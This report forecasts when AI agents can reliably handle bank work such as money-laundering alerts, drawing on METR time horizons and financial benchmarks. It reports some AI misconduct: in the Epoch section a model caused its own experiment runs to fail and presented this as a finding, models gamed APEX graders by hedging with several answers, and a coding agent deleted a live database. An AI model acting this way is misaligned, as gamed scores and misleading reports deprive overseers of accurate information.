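Even METR's 80% horizons are disputed. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the LessWrong reanalysis that fitted four curves to METR's results, Jonas Moss argued that they were too long by roughly a factor of ten.

The argument depends on what "80% success on one-hour tasks" means. It could mean an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of average difficulty, which Moss calls the typical horizon, or on a one-hour task picked at random, the marginal horizon. Suppose a third of tasks are easy, a third average and a third hard, and a system succeeds on 96% of the easy ones, 80% of the average ones and 40% of the hard ones. Its success rate on a random task is only 72%. Hard tasks lower the average by more than easy ones raise it, because success on easy ones can't exceed 100%.

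The typical and marginal definitions of the horizon agree at 50%, but in Moss's model they were far apart at 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes by the typical definition and 0.8 minutes by the marginal one, compared with the 15 minutes METR published. Moss argued that the marginal figure is the one that matters in practice. It would also be the relevant figure for a bank, which can't choose to receive only alerts of average difficulty.

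A METR researcher replied that METR doesn't calculate typical horizons. It never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, and it fits its curve to every attempt at every task, easy or hard, so its 80% figure should be closer to the marginal horizon. Moss conceded that the post had misdescribed METR's method, but doubted that the method gives a true marginal horizon either.

A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal horizon was the right one to estimate. But for recent leading models, their own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's gave horizons several times shorter than METR's. The suspected cause was how the tasks for which METR had only guessed the human time were handled. Moss's model treated those guesses like measured times, so errors in the guesses looked like real differences in difficulty.

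The claim of a tenfold error hasn't held up, because it rested on a mistaken account of what METR had calculated. METR's later work suggests that its 80% horizons are more likely too short than too long. Correcting for noise in the human times would lengthen them by about 20% (anywhere from 0% to 50%), and fitting other reasonable curves could lengthen them by up to 100%. Still, two competent statistical models of almost the same data gave results that differed by far more than a factor of two, and Moss concluded that estimates of 80% horizons depend mostly on their assumptions. At the current pace, a factor of two equals 3.6 months of progress, and a factor of ten equals a year.

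### Right once and right every time

A system can be right 98% of the time and still be unpredictable from one case to the next. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

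The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They got at least one of the four questions right in every family, but got all four right in only 85.8% of families on average. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, got all four right in 92.4%. Weaker models had a far larger gap between how often they got at least one right and how often they got all four right, up to 80 percentage points. A supplier's demonstration would hide almost all of that gap because it needs to work only once.

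If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all four would be right 89% of the time. If the errors were concentrated in a few difficult families, the figure would be close to 97%. The measured 85.8% suggests that the errors were scattered, so success on one version of a question did little to predict success on the next.

On METR's tasks, by contrast, repeated attempts at an identical task usually have the same result. The two findings come from very different tests, but together they suggest that a bank should test a system on altered copies of its cases, not just run the same files twice. For instance, it could change the customer's name in a payment history or reorder the transactions.

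Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual tasks than with text. This is a greater concern for customer checks that rely on scanned passports and payslips than for alerts made up of account data.

It may be unfair to demand 99% from software if people don't achieve it. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a horizon based on the success rate of METR's human testers instead of a fixed percentage. This horizon has risen much more steeply than the 50% horizon. People fail long tasks too, so the standard falls as tasks get longer. However, METR's testers were outsiders to the work, and METR says they often failed for irrelevant reasons. A bank's experienced analysts would probably set a higher standard. The bank can measure it by having a second team recheck a sample of the analysts' closed files.

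### What a human reviewer adds

A bank doesn't have to wait for the system to become reliable enough by itself. It can have people check the output, as some rules require anyway. If the system handles N cases with a success rate of p, and reviewers catch a share c of its errors, the number still wrong is

N × (1 − p) × (1 − c)

A system with a 98% success rate makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases. If reviewers catch 80% of them, 40 remain, and the combined success rate is 99.6%. Without review, the system would reach 99.6% about eight months after it reaches 98% under the constant-failure formula, and about 14 months after under the logistic curve for Opus 4.6. Review can therefore bring a deployment forward by roughly that much, provided reviewers do catch 80% of the errors.

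It may not. The figures below are invented, and each row changes the basic case in one respect unless it states otherwise.

| Assumption, for 10,000 cases | Still wrong after review |
|---|---|
| Basic case: system 98% correct, reviewers catch 80% of errors | 40 |
| Reviewers tire and catch only 40% in the second half of the queue | 80 |
| Reviewers catch only 30% of half the errors, because those files look convincing | 90 |
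| System improves to 99%, but reviewers relax and catch only 60% | 40 |
| Reviewers also overturn 1% of the correct decisions | 138 |
| A second, independent reviewer catches 80% of what the first missed | 8 |
| A second reviewer catches only 20% of what the first missed | 32 |

Reviewer tiredness doubles the errors and cuts the time gained to about five months under the constant-failure formula. The row in which the system improves is harder to plan for, because reviewers are more likely to stop looking for errors that appear once in 100 files than once in 50. A better model can therefore leave the final result unchanged.

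Correlation between the system's errors and the reviewer's is harder to notice. A language model's mistaken case summary can be fluent and well organised, and a reviewer who reads only the summary has the same wrong facts as the system. In the table, adding a second reviewer who reads the same summary removes eight more errors, while adding an independent one would remove 32. Having the second reviewer open the original records would probably help more. A checker that is another copy of the same AI model is likely to have the same weakness.

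Errors can also be correlated across cases. If the 200 errors are independent, the monthly total will usually be between about 170 and 230. But suppose a payment supplier changes its message format once every five months, and the system misreads 1,000 files each time. The average is still 200 a month, but the bank has four months without errors and then a failure that it may have to explain to its supervisor. Reviewers have a better chance of noticing 1,000 identical mistakes than 200 scattered ones, but if they miss the pattern, they may miss nearly all 1,000.

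The number of remaining errors also doesn't show how serious they are. If 500 of the 10,000 alerts are suspicious and all 40 remaining errors are suspicious alerts that the system closed, the bank misses 8% of the suspicious alerts. If all 40 are harmless alerts that the system passed on to investigators, the bank misses none but wastes some of the investigators' time.

Review also adds work. At ten minutes a file, checking 10,000 one-hour alerts takes about 1,700 hours, a sixth of the original work. METR cautions that halving the number of human interventions probably won't halve the labour, because the remaining failures tend to be more complex and take longer to fix. If a bank cuts each check to two minutes to save time, it changes c and has to measure it again. It can do this by slipping files with known errors into the queue, preferably errors the system has actually made, since reviewers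 may find invented ones easier to spot.

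## Allowing for the gap between benchmarks and real work

A date calculated from METR's horizons, at any success rate, assumes that a model does as well on a bank's cases as on METR's tasks. Until 2026 there was little evidence of how wrong this assumption might be. Then OpenAI and Google published figures on how often agents succeed at the work of the companies' own employees, and the agents did much worse than their benchmark results suggest.

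### Why benchmarks favour what AI does best

Testers want tasks that a program can score, because such scoring is cheap and consistent. Developers want the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, which needs a quick and dependable signal of success. Benchmarks therefore contain many of the tasks on which models improve fastest. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is harder to apply when nobody can say exactly what counts as a good result, or when the result takes a long time to emerge, as it does when researchers decide what to study next. A bank's decision to make a 20-year loan is similar, because its success can also take years to confirm.

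Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that high scores may also fail to carry over to a job because testers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier models could do, not by what people can do.

Success at a whole job can depend on the part that benchmarks leave out. Suppose an analyst reviewing a money-laundering alert has to add up the payments and then judge whether the customer's explanation is plausible. A system that gets the sums right in 99% of cases and the judgment right in 70% completes 69.3% of reviews correctly. Raising arithmetic accuracy to 99.9% would remove nine in ten of the arithmetic errors, a large gain on an arithmetic benchmark, but would raise the share of correct reviews only to 69.9%.

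### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the most detailed figures on real work. OpenAI's researchers give coding agents tasks throughout the day, and the company estimates how many the agents complete without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these results:

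| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an earlier version of the method. An AI agent classifies each task as a success or a failure. The time a person would have needed is also an estimate, so the task lengths are less certain than those METR gets by timing people. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is unclear, so its figures still lean towards work that someone can check. The success rate on other work may well be lower.

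Success without help is also a strict standard. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, whereas a researcher may send an agent a vague request and expect to correct the agent along the way. In the six months before the September edition, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A bank could use such a system to assist its staff long before it could let the system handle a case alone.

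Success varied even more between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. This 54-point difference is more than twice the improvement on two-to-four-hour tasks since March. The low score was in programming, where benchmark results are strongest, so a bank can't assume that agents that do well in a field can do every job within it.

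METR's logistic formula can convert the two time bands into a rough horizon for OpenAI's internal work. With each band placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the horizon at 50% success rises from 51 minutes on the March figures to 2.2 hours on the October figures, which means it doubled about every five months. The horizon at 80% success rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, a rate that would double it in 19 months.

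A curve fitted to only two bands is fragile, and the 80% figures are especially so because they lie outside both. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16. The 50% figure is less fragile. It is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured for public models in November.

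### Naam's 33-fold gap

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that figures like these discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. METR hasn't measured every recent model, so Naam estimates the missing horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compares them with the companies' internal horizons at 80% success. The next table gives the ratios and the delay each implies if horizons double every 3.6 months.

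| Forecast or estimate | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon estimated for the company's own models | 33 (18 months) | 41 (19 months) |
| Horizon estimated for the best model on 1 September | 133 (25 months) | 177 (27 months) |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 (24 months) | 114 (25 months) |

The best model on 1 September had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing this by the ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes derived from the two time bands.

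Naam also argues that the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no data from real work when they built their models, but thinks they should now revise their dates.

### Four objections to the comparison

In an addendum, Naam answers the objections that Epoch's index may be the wrong measure, that some real tasks are impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. A fourth objection comes from OpenAI's own warning about its data, that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

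The objection to the index has some merit, because a model's Epoch score varies by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Converting from the overall score can therefore overestimate the horizon for work that is mostly programming.

METR's direct measurements suggest that this has happened. Naam's estimate for September was 26.7 hours at 80% success, but METR's best result in November was 27 hours at 50%. METR's 80% horizons for six recent models were between a tenth and a quarter of their 50% horizons. If the same holds for the newest models, their 80% horizon is roughly three to six hours, or 13 to 31 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The 133-fold figure looks much too high, but the 33-fold figure is just above this range.

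Errors in human completion times are too small to explain the rest of the gap. Even the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler tested would only reduce a 33-fold gap to 14-fold.

Impossible tasks could matter more. METR tries to remove tasks with faulty instructions, but a researcher can easily ask an agent to repair something with a file that no longer exists, or to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. If a fifth of requests are impossible, even the best agent has an 80% horizon of zero. If a fifth of the tasks in both of OpenAI's October bands were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be 44 minutes instead of 16. This would close a good part of the gap, though a fifth is a guess.

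A bank shouldn't remove such cases from its own calculation, because customers do send incomplete documents. Analysts handle these every day by asking for the missing page or passing the file to someone who can. An agent that invents an answer instead has failed the task.

Changes in what researchers delegate could push the result either way. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the higher success rates could reflect better choices about what to delegate as well as stronger models. But people also delegate more ambitious tasks as agents improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the share of individual users giving OpenAI's Codex at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

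Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this, because four-hour tasks can also become harder. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of routine four-hour tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If the share of routine tasks falls from half to a quarter, its success rate falls from 50% to 35%, even though the agent hasn't changed. This is a good reason to doubt that the gap is widening as fast as Naam believes, but it doesn't explain why the gap was so large to begin with.

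The objection about Anthropic is hard to test. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. This measure can't be converted into a horizon for unaided work. Anthropic kept much of the other evidence private by redacting it from METR's report, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

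The similar results at OpenAI and Google suggest that the gap isn't limited to one company. Its size may still differ between suppliers, so a bank should measure it for the model it intends to buy.

### A constant gap and a widening one

If real work always lags the benchmark by the same factor G, the delay is D × log₂(G), the same formula as for an error in the starting horizon. For G = 33 and a doubling time D of 3.6 months, the delay is 5.04 doublings, or 18 months. At the lower ratio of 13, it is 13 months. With a 33-fold gap and a seven-month doubling time, the delay would be almost three years.

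The correction works only if horizons on real work double as fast as those on the benchmark. If they double more slowly, G grows every month and no fixed number of months will correct the forecast. The forecaster then has to extrapolate from the real-work horizon and its doubling time instead of the benchmark's. The next table starts from a horizon of 12 minutes at 80% success, Naam's figure for OpenAI.

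| Doubling time on real work | Months to one-hour tasks | Months to eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (constant gap) | 8 | 19 |
| 5 months (OpenAI's 50% horizon, March to October) | 12 | 27 |
| 7 months (METR's long-run trend) | 16 | 37 |
| 19 months (OpenAI's 80% horizon, March to October) | 44 | 101 |

The last row is a poor basis for a forecast because it uses seven months of data and a curve fitted to two time bands. But it shows how much depends on the growth rate at high reliability. From March to October, the benchmark trend outpaced OpenAI's internal work by a factor of only about 1.5 at 50% success, compared with three at 80%. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October, the factor at 80% would have been two.

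On this evidence, a planner can reasonably add 13 to 18 months to a date forecast from benchmarks for work like that of OpenAI's researchers. Forecasts of high reliability on long tasks have much less support, because nobody has shown that, at success rates of 80% or above, time horizons on real work grow as fast as those on the benchmark.

### Judgment tasks at METR and Epoch

OpenAI's delegated tasks are mostly technical, while METR's November tests included work that depends more on judgment. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

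Even so, the models are improving at this work. According to Newsroom America, METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A forecaster can't estimate a doubling time from two such grades. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often a model agrees with experts about which of two research proposals is better. Experienced AI safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments in which the researchers felt strongly confident, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, while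 chance would give 50%. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the model's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done no better than chance.

Experienced people disagreed on nearly a quarter of the pairs even after this filtering. If two of a bank's analysts agree on only 77% of difficult alerts, the bank can't expect a system graded against one of them to score near 100%.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results on the points it would check in an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

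The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. While running a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, and a supervisor who read only that report would probably have believed it.

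Epoch's staff, however, now partly automate one task, making basic charts. Epoch dropped this task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. A score can rise for a long time with little effect on how people work, until the output is good enough that they stop redoing it.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's capability index. This supports the suspicion that the gap differs between suppliers. It also means a bank can't choose between two models on an index score alone.

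These tests cover a handful of tasks at two small organisations that study AI, so they are not enough to set a discount for banking. But they show that the gap is widest where staff have to choose an approach or notice that something has gone wrong, and alert review routinely requires both.

### More code, few more releases

Even when an agent completes a task, the organisation may gain less than the success rate suggests. Suppose coding is a third of the work of producing a software release, and AI makes it three times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by only 29%. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 50%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it.

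Agents at OpenAI now run each day for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, eleven times as long as before, and some staff complain about "AI slop". The Rundown AI also describes the effort of checking AI output. On 6 October OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

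A trial by METR is still often cited as evidence that AI slows programmers down. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers did on their own open-source projects. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, and in February 2026 METR said that developers were probably getting more help from AI than a year before. It also had to redesign the experiment because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most, which made the measured benefit too small.

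The slowdown no longer applies, but the developers' mistaken belief is still a useful warning. Analysts may say a system saves them time when it actually slows them down, so a bank should time the work rather than rely on their estimates.

### Estimating a discount from a firm's own cases

A bank can replace OpenAI's ratio with its own by running a model on a sample of real cases. It should draw the cases at random from recent files, including the incomplete and confusing ones, because cases picked by a supplier or manager would bring back the selection effect. If suspicious cases are rare, the bank can include more of them and weight the results to match the normal mix.

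The system gets the information and tools that the analyst had when the case was open, but not the analyst's notes or the final decision. Two experienced people should decide each case independently, so the bank can find out how often they agree. They should then grade the system's work without knowing whether a person or a model produced it. Using a model as the only grader is risky because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

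If success falls as cases take longer, the bank can fit METR's curve and read off the model's horizon on those cases at, say, 80% success. G is the same model's benchmark horizon divided by this figure, and the discount in months is D × log₂(G). Both horizons must be for the same success rate. If a planner compared a 50% benchmark horizon with an 80% horizon on real cases, the discount would already include the delay for higher reliability, and adding that delay separately would count it twice.

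The sample has to be fairly large. If a system gets 80 of 100 cases right, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 71% to 87%. With a curve as shallow as the one for OpenAI's October data, that range corresponds to a factor of 4.6 in the horizon, or eight months at the current pace. With 400 cases, the range shrinks to about four months. The interval would be wider if many cases shared a customer or payment type, since those cases would tend to succeed or fail together.

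Testing one model measures the gap at only one moment. The bank should also run an older model on the same cases to find out whether the gap is stable. Keeping the cases fixed also removes the problem of changing delegation. If the horizon on the bank's cases has grown about as much from the older model to the newer one as the benchmark horizon has, a constant discount is reasonable.

If it has grown less, or if the length of a case doesn't predict success at all, the bank can extrapolate from its own scores and leave the benchmark out. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) suit this better than percentages because they have no ceiling. Suppose last year's model got 60% of the sample right and this year's gets 80%. The odds have risen from 1.5 to 4, a factor of 2.7 in a year. At that pace, they would reach 49, a success rate of 98%, in about two and a half years. Two models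 are a weak basis for a trend, so the bank should run each new model on the same sample and keep that sample secret from suppliers.

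## Testing models on financial work

Before a bank runs a system on its own files, it can look at public tests of financial work. Most of these tests cover the work of analysts, investment bankers and accountants. There is less research on money-laundering alerts and customer checks, where an error could do a bank more harm.

### Questions about company filings

*Finance Agent v2*, a test from the AI testing company Vals AI, has 927 questions about public companies at the level of a second- or third-year investment-bank analyst. In one, the agent has to rank the large American banks by how much capital they hold above the regulatory minimum. The agent has two hours per question and six tools, including a calculator and a search of official company filings. Vals AI runs each model three times on 450 questions that it keeps private.

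Three language models grade the answers against a checklist. Some items are "dealbreakers", facts or figures without which the answer is useless. An answer that gets a dealbreaker wrong scores zero, and any other answer earns partial credit. A stricter score counts only answers that satisfy every item.

On 29 October 2026, the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 65.4% with partial credit. The best strict score was 55.8%. The best score for each type of question was 84.8% on earnings analysis, 52.0% on comparing companies' valuations, and 34.5% on building financial models.

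General ability predicts these scores poorly. OpenAI's successive releases have barely improved, with GPT-5.5 scoring 51.8%, GPT-6 Astra 53.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol 52.0%. GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks but ranks 34th here.

### Investment banking and financial advice

Mercor, a company that sells expert-written data and evaluations, runs a benchmark called APEX-Agents that tests AI agents on the work of bankers, consultants and lawyers. Practitioners from firms such as Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan built the banking tasks. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* describes a sample task in which the agent edits a spreadsheet model of a merger to show how much each company's shareholders would gain or lose under two bid premiums and two proportions of cash. Each of the eight resulting percentages must match the expert's figure to two decimal places. An agent that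 gets seven right earns partial credit, but the task counts as a failure on the stricter measure, which is the share of tasks completed fully on the first attempt.

In January 2026, *APEX-Agents* (Hsia, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reported a best first-attempt score of 24.0% across the three professions. By September the best score for banking alone was 71.3%, from Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of that rise comes from changes to the benchmark, and Mercor doesn't say which version produced the September score.

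In July, Mercor found that models were raising their scores by hedging, or giving several answers to a question that has only one. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. The old grader checked whether the right figure appeared somewhere in the response, so an extra guess could only help. Mercor rewrote the tasks to make the right answer clearer, told models not to hedge, and had the grader give no credit for hedged items. Some older models' first-attempt scores fell by more than 20%.

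Gemini 3.5 Flash led the overall table in June with 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, but scored 11.9% on the September banking list. The drop suggests how misleading the old grading could be, though hedging may not explain all of it because the tasks and agent software also differ. A loan officer who received both "approve" and "decline" from a model that hedges would still have to work out which was right.

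Before the revision, banking was the hardest of the three professions in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. The best score was 55.7% in banking, 67.9% in law and 67.3% in consulting.

The revised benchmark also measures consistency. Across all three professions, the best first-attempt score is 68.6%, and the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, completes 56.3% of tasks in all four runs. If every attempt at every task had an independent 68.6% chance of success, a model would complete only 22% of tasks in all four runs. Most failures therefore recur on the same tasks, as they do on METR's. Where results vary, Bennett and colleagues found that an agent would sometimes search the project's emails for the firm's conventions and sometimes never look. A bank can make that search compulsory in the software around the agent.

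*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of 44 occupations, uses human judgment instead of a checklist. Its finance occupations include personal financial advisers, and its tasks take an expert seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field compares the model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and records a win, tie or loss. This can catch faults that nobody thought to put on a checklist, but the win rate doesn't measure how often the model makes errors, because a model can win with advice that is unsuitable for the client if the professional's advice is worse.

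### Closing the books

Accountants close a company's books each month by matching its records and correcting what doesn't agree. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 such tasks in ten fictional companies. Experts with a median of 11 years' experience wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and a language model did the grading. In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of tasks fully right in all eight runs.

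That last figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. Mercor chose tasks on which three leading models had already scored low. The grader also rejected 21 of 820 correct items in a check against human experts. At that error rate, a perfect answer to a typical task with ten criteria would pass about 77% of the time, and eight perfect answers in a row would all pass only 13% of the time. The grader's mistakes are probably less independent than this calculation assumes. A bank that relies on a model as grader will also have some correct work rejected.

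By late November the top score in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* had risen 15 points to 71.5% of criteria. The benchmark now has 100 tasks and penalises hedging, so the rise doesn't reflect model progress alone.

Benchek and colleagues also classified 74 poor attempts by the three best models. Reasoning errors made up 59% to 79% of each model's failures, and none involved the use of tools. In one example, a law firm's ledger and its main accounts both showed a balance of zero for costs paid on clients' behalf. Muse Spark 1.1 concluded that the records agreed and missed $23,500 of fees the firm had booked to the wrong account. A system reviewing alerts could likewise mistake a missing record for a sign that nothing is wrong.

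Tool use was a bigger problem in late 2025. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) found that most failures came from logging in, uploading files and sending messages, while the arithmetic was usually right. Agents have probably become better at operating software since then, although the two tests used different systems.

The research company Penrose tested models on a year of one real software company's accounts. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* quotes Penrose's finding that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Each month starts from the previous month's balances, so an early mistake carries forward. A system with a 95% chance of closing any one month without a serious error would have a 54% chance of closing all twelve without one.

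Models do much better when the work is a single repeated step. In Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, leading models and outsourced accountants sorted the same 2,000 transactions into accounts, and the models outperformed the accountants. Digits sells a competing product, so it has an interest in the result, but the result is plausible because one wrong classification doesn't affect the next.

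### Money-laundering alerts and customer rules

Studies of alert review report both recall, the share of suspicious alerts that the system passes on to investigators, and precision, the share of passed-on alerts that are suspicious. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) reports a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.18 for a system of fixed rules. At those rates, for every 100 suspicious alerts, the system misses 22 and sends investigators the other 78 along with about 355 harmless ones.

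The study combines precision and recall into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The rules scored 0.29, conventional machine learning on account data scored 0.51, and a model of the links between accounts scored 0.56. Language models alone did worse than these. The best results came from a system that retrieved evidence for the language model and then checked its conclusions, so a bank gains little from testing a language model alone on alerts.

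F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A bank that could be penalised for a missed case should look at recall first, then at how many false alarms its investigators can handle.

*The Harness Is the Model*, from November 2026, tested agents on 11 groups of banking conduct rules while varying the software around them. The differences between rules were much larger than most of the differences between software setups. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports these shares of cases handled correctly:

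| Rule group | Correct cases, across five software setups |
|---|---|
| Identity verification | 100% |
| Complaints | 100% |
| Appropriateness | 94% to 100% |
| Third-party access | 85% to 100% |
| Credit withdrawal | 67% to 71% |

The agents could not reliably count the 14 days a customer has to cancel a loan, a right called credit withdrawal. They made similar mistakes with a 13-month limit on claims for unauthorised payments. Adding a second agent as a reviewer raised the score on those claims from 68.8% to 87.5%, but the score on credit withdrawal stayed at 66.7%, plausibly because the reviewer miscounted too. Ordinary code can count days, so a bank should use it for that step instead of the model.

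The perfect identity score is for following a rule. It doesn't mean that the agents could spot a forged passport.

Investigations also vary greatly in size. *AMLBench* (2026) tests agents on tracing real cryptocurrency thefts and frauds. GPT-6 Astra used 90,000 tokens (pieces of text) on one of the smallest cases and 7.1 million on the Bybit case, 79 times as many. A firm that ran a pilot only on simple cases would badly underestimate the cost.

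### Whether finance keeps pace with software

The odds of success are again a better basis for a trend than percentages. In METR's formula, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the time horizon and β is the slope. Doubling h multiplies the odds by 2^β, so if h doubles every D months, the odds double every D/β months. In METR's software trend, D is 3.6 months. With the slopes implied by the six models' horizons compared earlier, that trend predicts that the odds will double every four to six months.

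Three financial or partly financial tests have results for successive models:

| Test | Earlier best | Later best | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent, versions 1 and 1.1 | 48.3% (spring 2025) | 64.4% (May 2026) | 13 months |
| Finance Agent v2 | 51.5% (model from May 2026 or earlier) | 65.4% (October 2026) | 7 months |
| APEX-Agents, all three professions | 24.0% (January 2026) | 49.6% (June 2026) | 3 months |

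The first score in the table is for OpenAI's o3, as The Decoder reported. The May 2026 score comes from Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, which used revised questions, so the 13-month figure is rough. The three-month figure for APEX-Agents predates Mercor's penalty for hedging.

Finance Agent v2 gives the cleanest comparison because both models answered the same questions. The odds of success implied by their scores doubled in seven months, slightly slower than the software trend. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two models, and the scores include partial credit, so they aren't true success rates. Still, it gives a bank no reason to assume that AI is improving faster at financial work than at software.

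The questions became harder between May and October, so the rise in the headline score from 64.4% to 65.4% understates progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 64.4% on the old version, scores 51.5% on the new one.

Going from 65.4% to 98% would take 4.7 doublings of the odds. Models would reach 98% in mid-2029 if each doubling took seven months, or in spring 2028 if each took four.

Models may never reach a perfect score on a test if some of its questions are faulty. The best score on *CorpFin*, Vals AI's test on long credit agreements, was 73.2% in August 2026, with the next two models less than two points behind. Vals AI then retired the test as saturated. A bank should check the remaining failures by hand for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys before concluding from such a plateau that models have stopped improving.

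### What the tests leave out

None of these tests uses the bank's own data. Finance Agent relies on public filings, and Mercor's companies are invented and well documented. Benchek and colleagues also left out tasks in which the agent would need to consult a person, although knowing when to ask is a large part of an accountant's job.

Rare, expensive errors barely affect an average score. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) points out that pass-or-fail scoring counts misspelling a command and deleting a company's live database, which a coding agent has done, as one failure each. Vals AI's dealbreakers partly address this, but a bank would need its own list of errors that it could not accept even once.

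A fixed test also doesn't measure how people adapt to the system to evade it. If money launderers learn that the system closes alerts whenever the file contains a plausible invoice, they will supply invoices. The system's error rate will then rise even though the model hasn't changed, and the old test cases won't show the increase.

Overall scores can hide unequal treatment too. Suppose a lender's system makes errors on 1% of applications from 9,000 customers and on 11% from another 1,000. That is 200 errors in 10,000, or 2% overall, which might look acceptable. The lender has to score each group separately to find the difference.

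Finally, most graders check only the answer. In the accounting test, for instance, the grader has no access to how the model reached its figures. A system that correctly refused a loan application, but for the wrong reason, would pass such a test. Where the lender must give reasons, an internal test should therefore grade the decision and the explanation separately.

### How many cases an internal test needs

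Once a bank has drawn its cases and had people grade them blind, it has to decide how many are enough. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n independent cases in a row without an error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model makes no errors in n test cases, the highest true error rate still reasonably consistent with that result is about 3/n. At that rate, the model would have about a 5% chance of making no errors. A model with no errors in 300 cases could therefore still have a true error rate of about 1%, which would mean about 100 errors a month on 10,000 monthly alerts.

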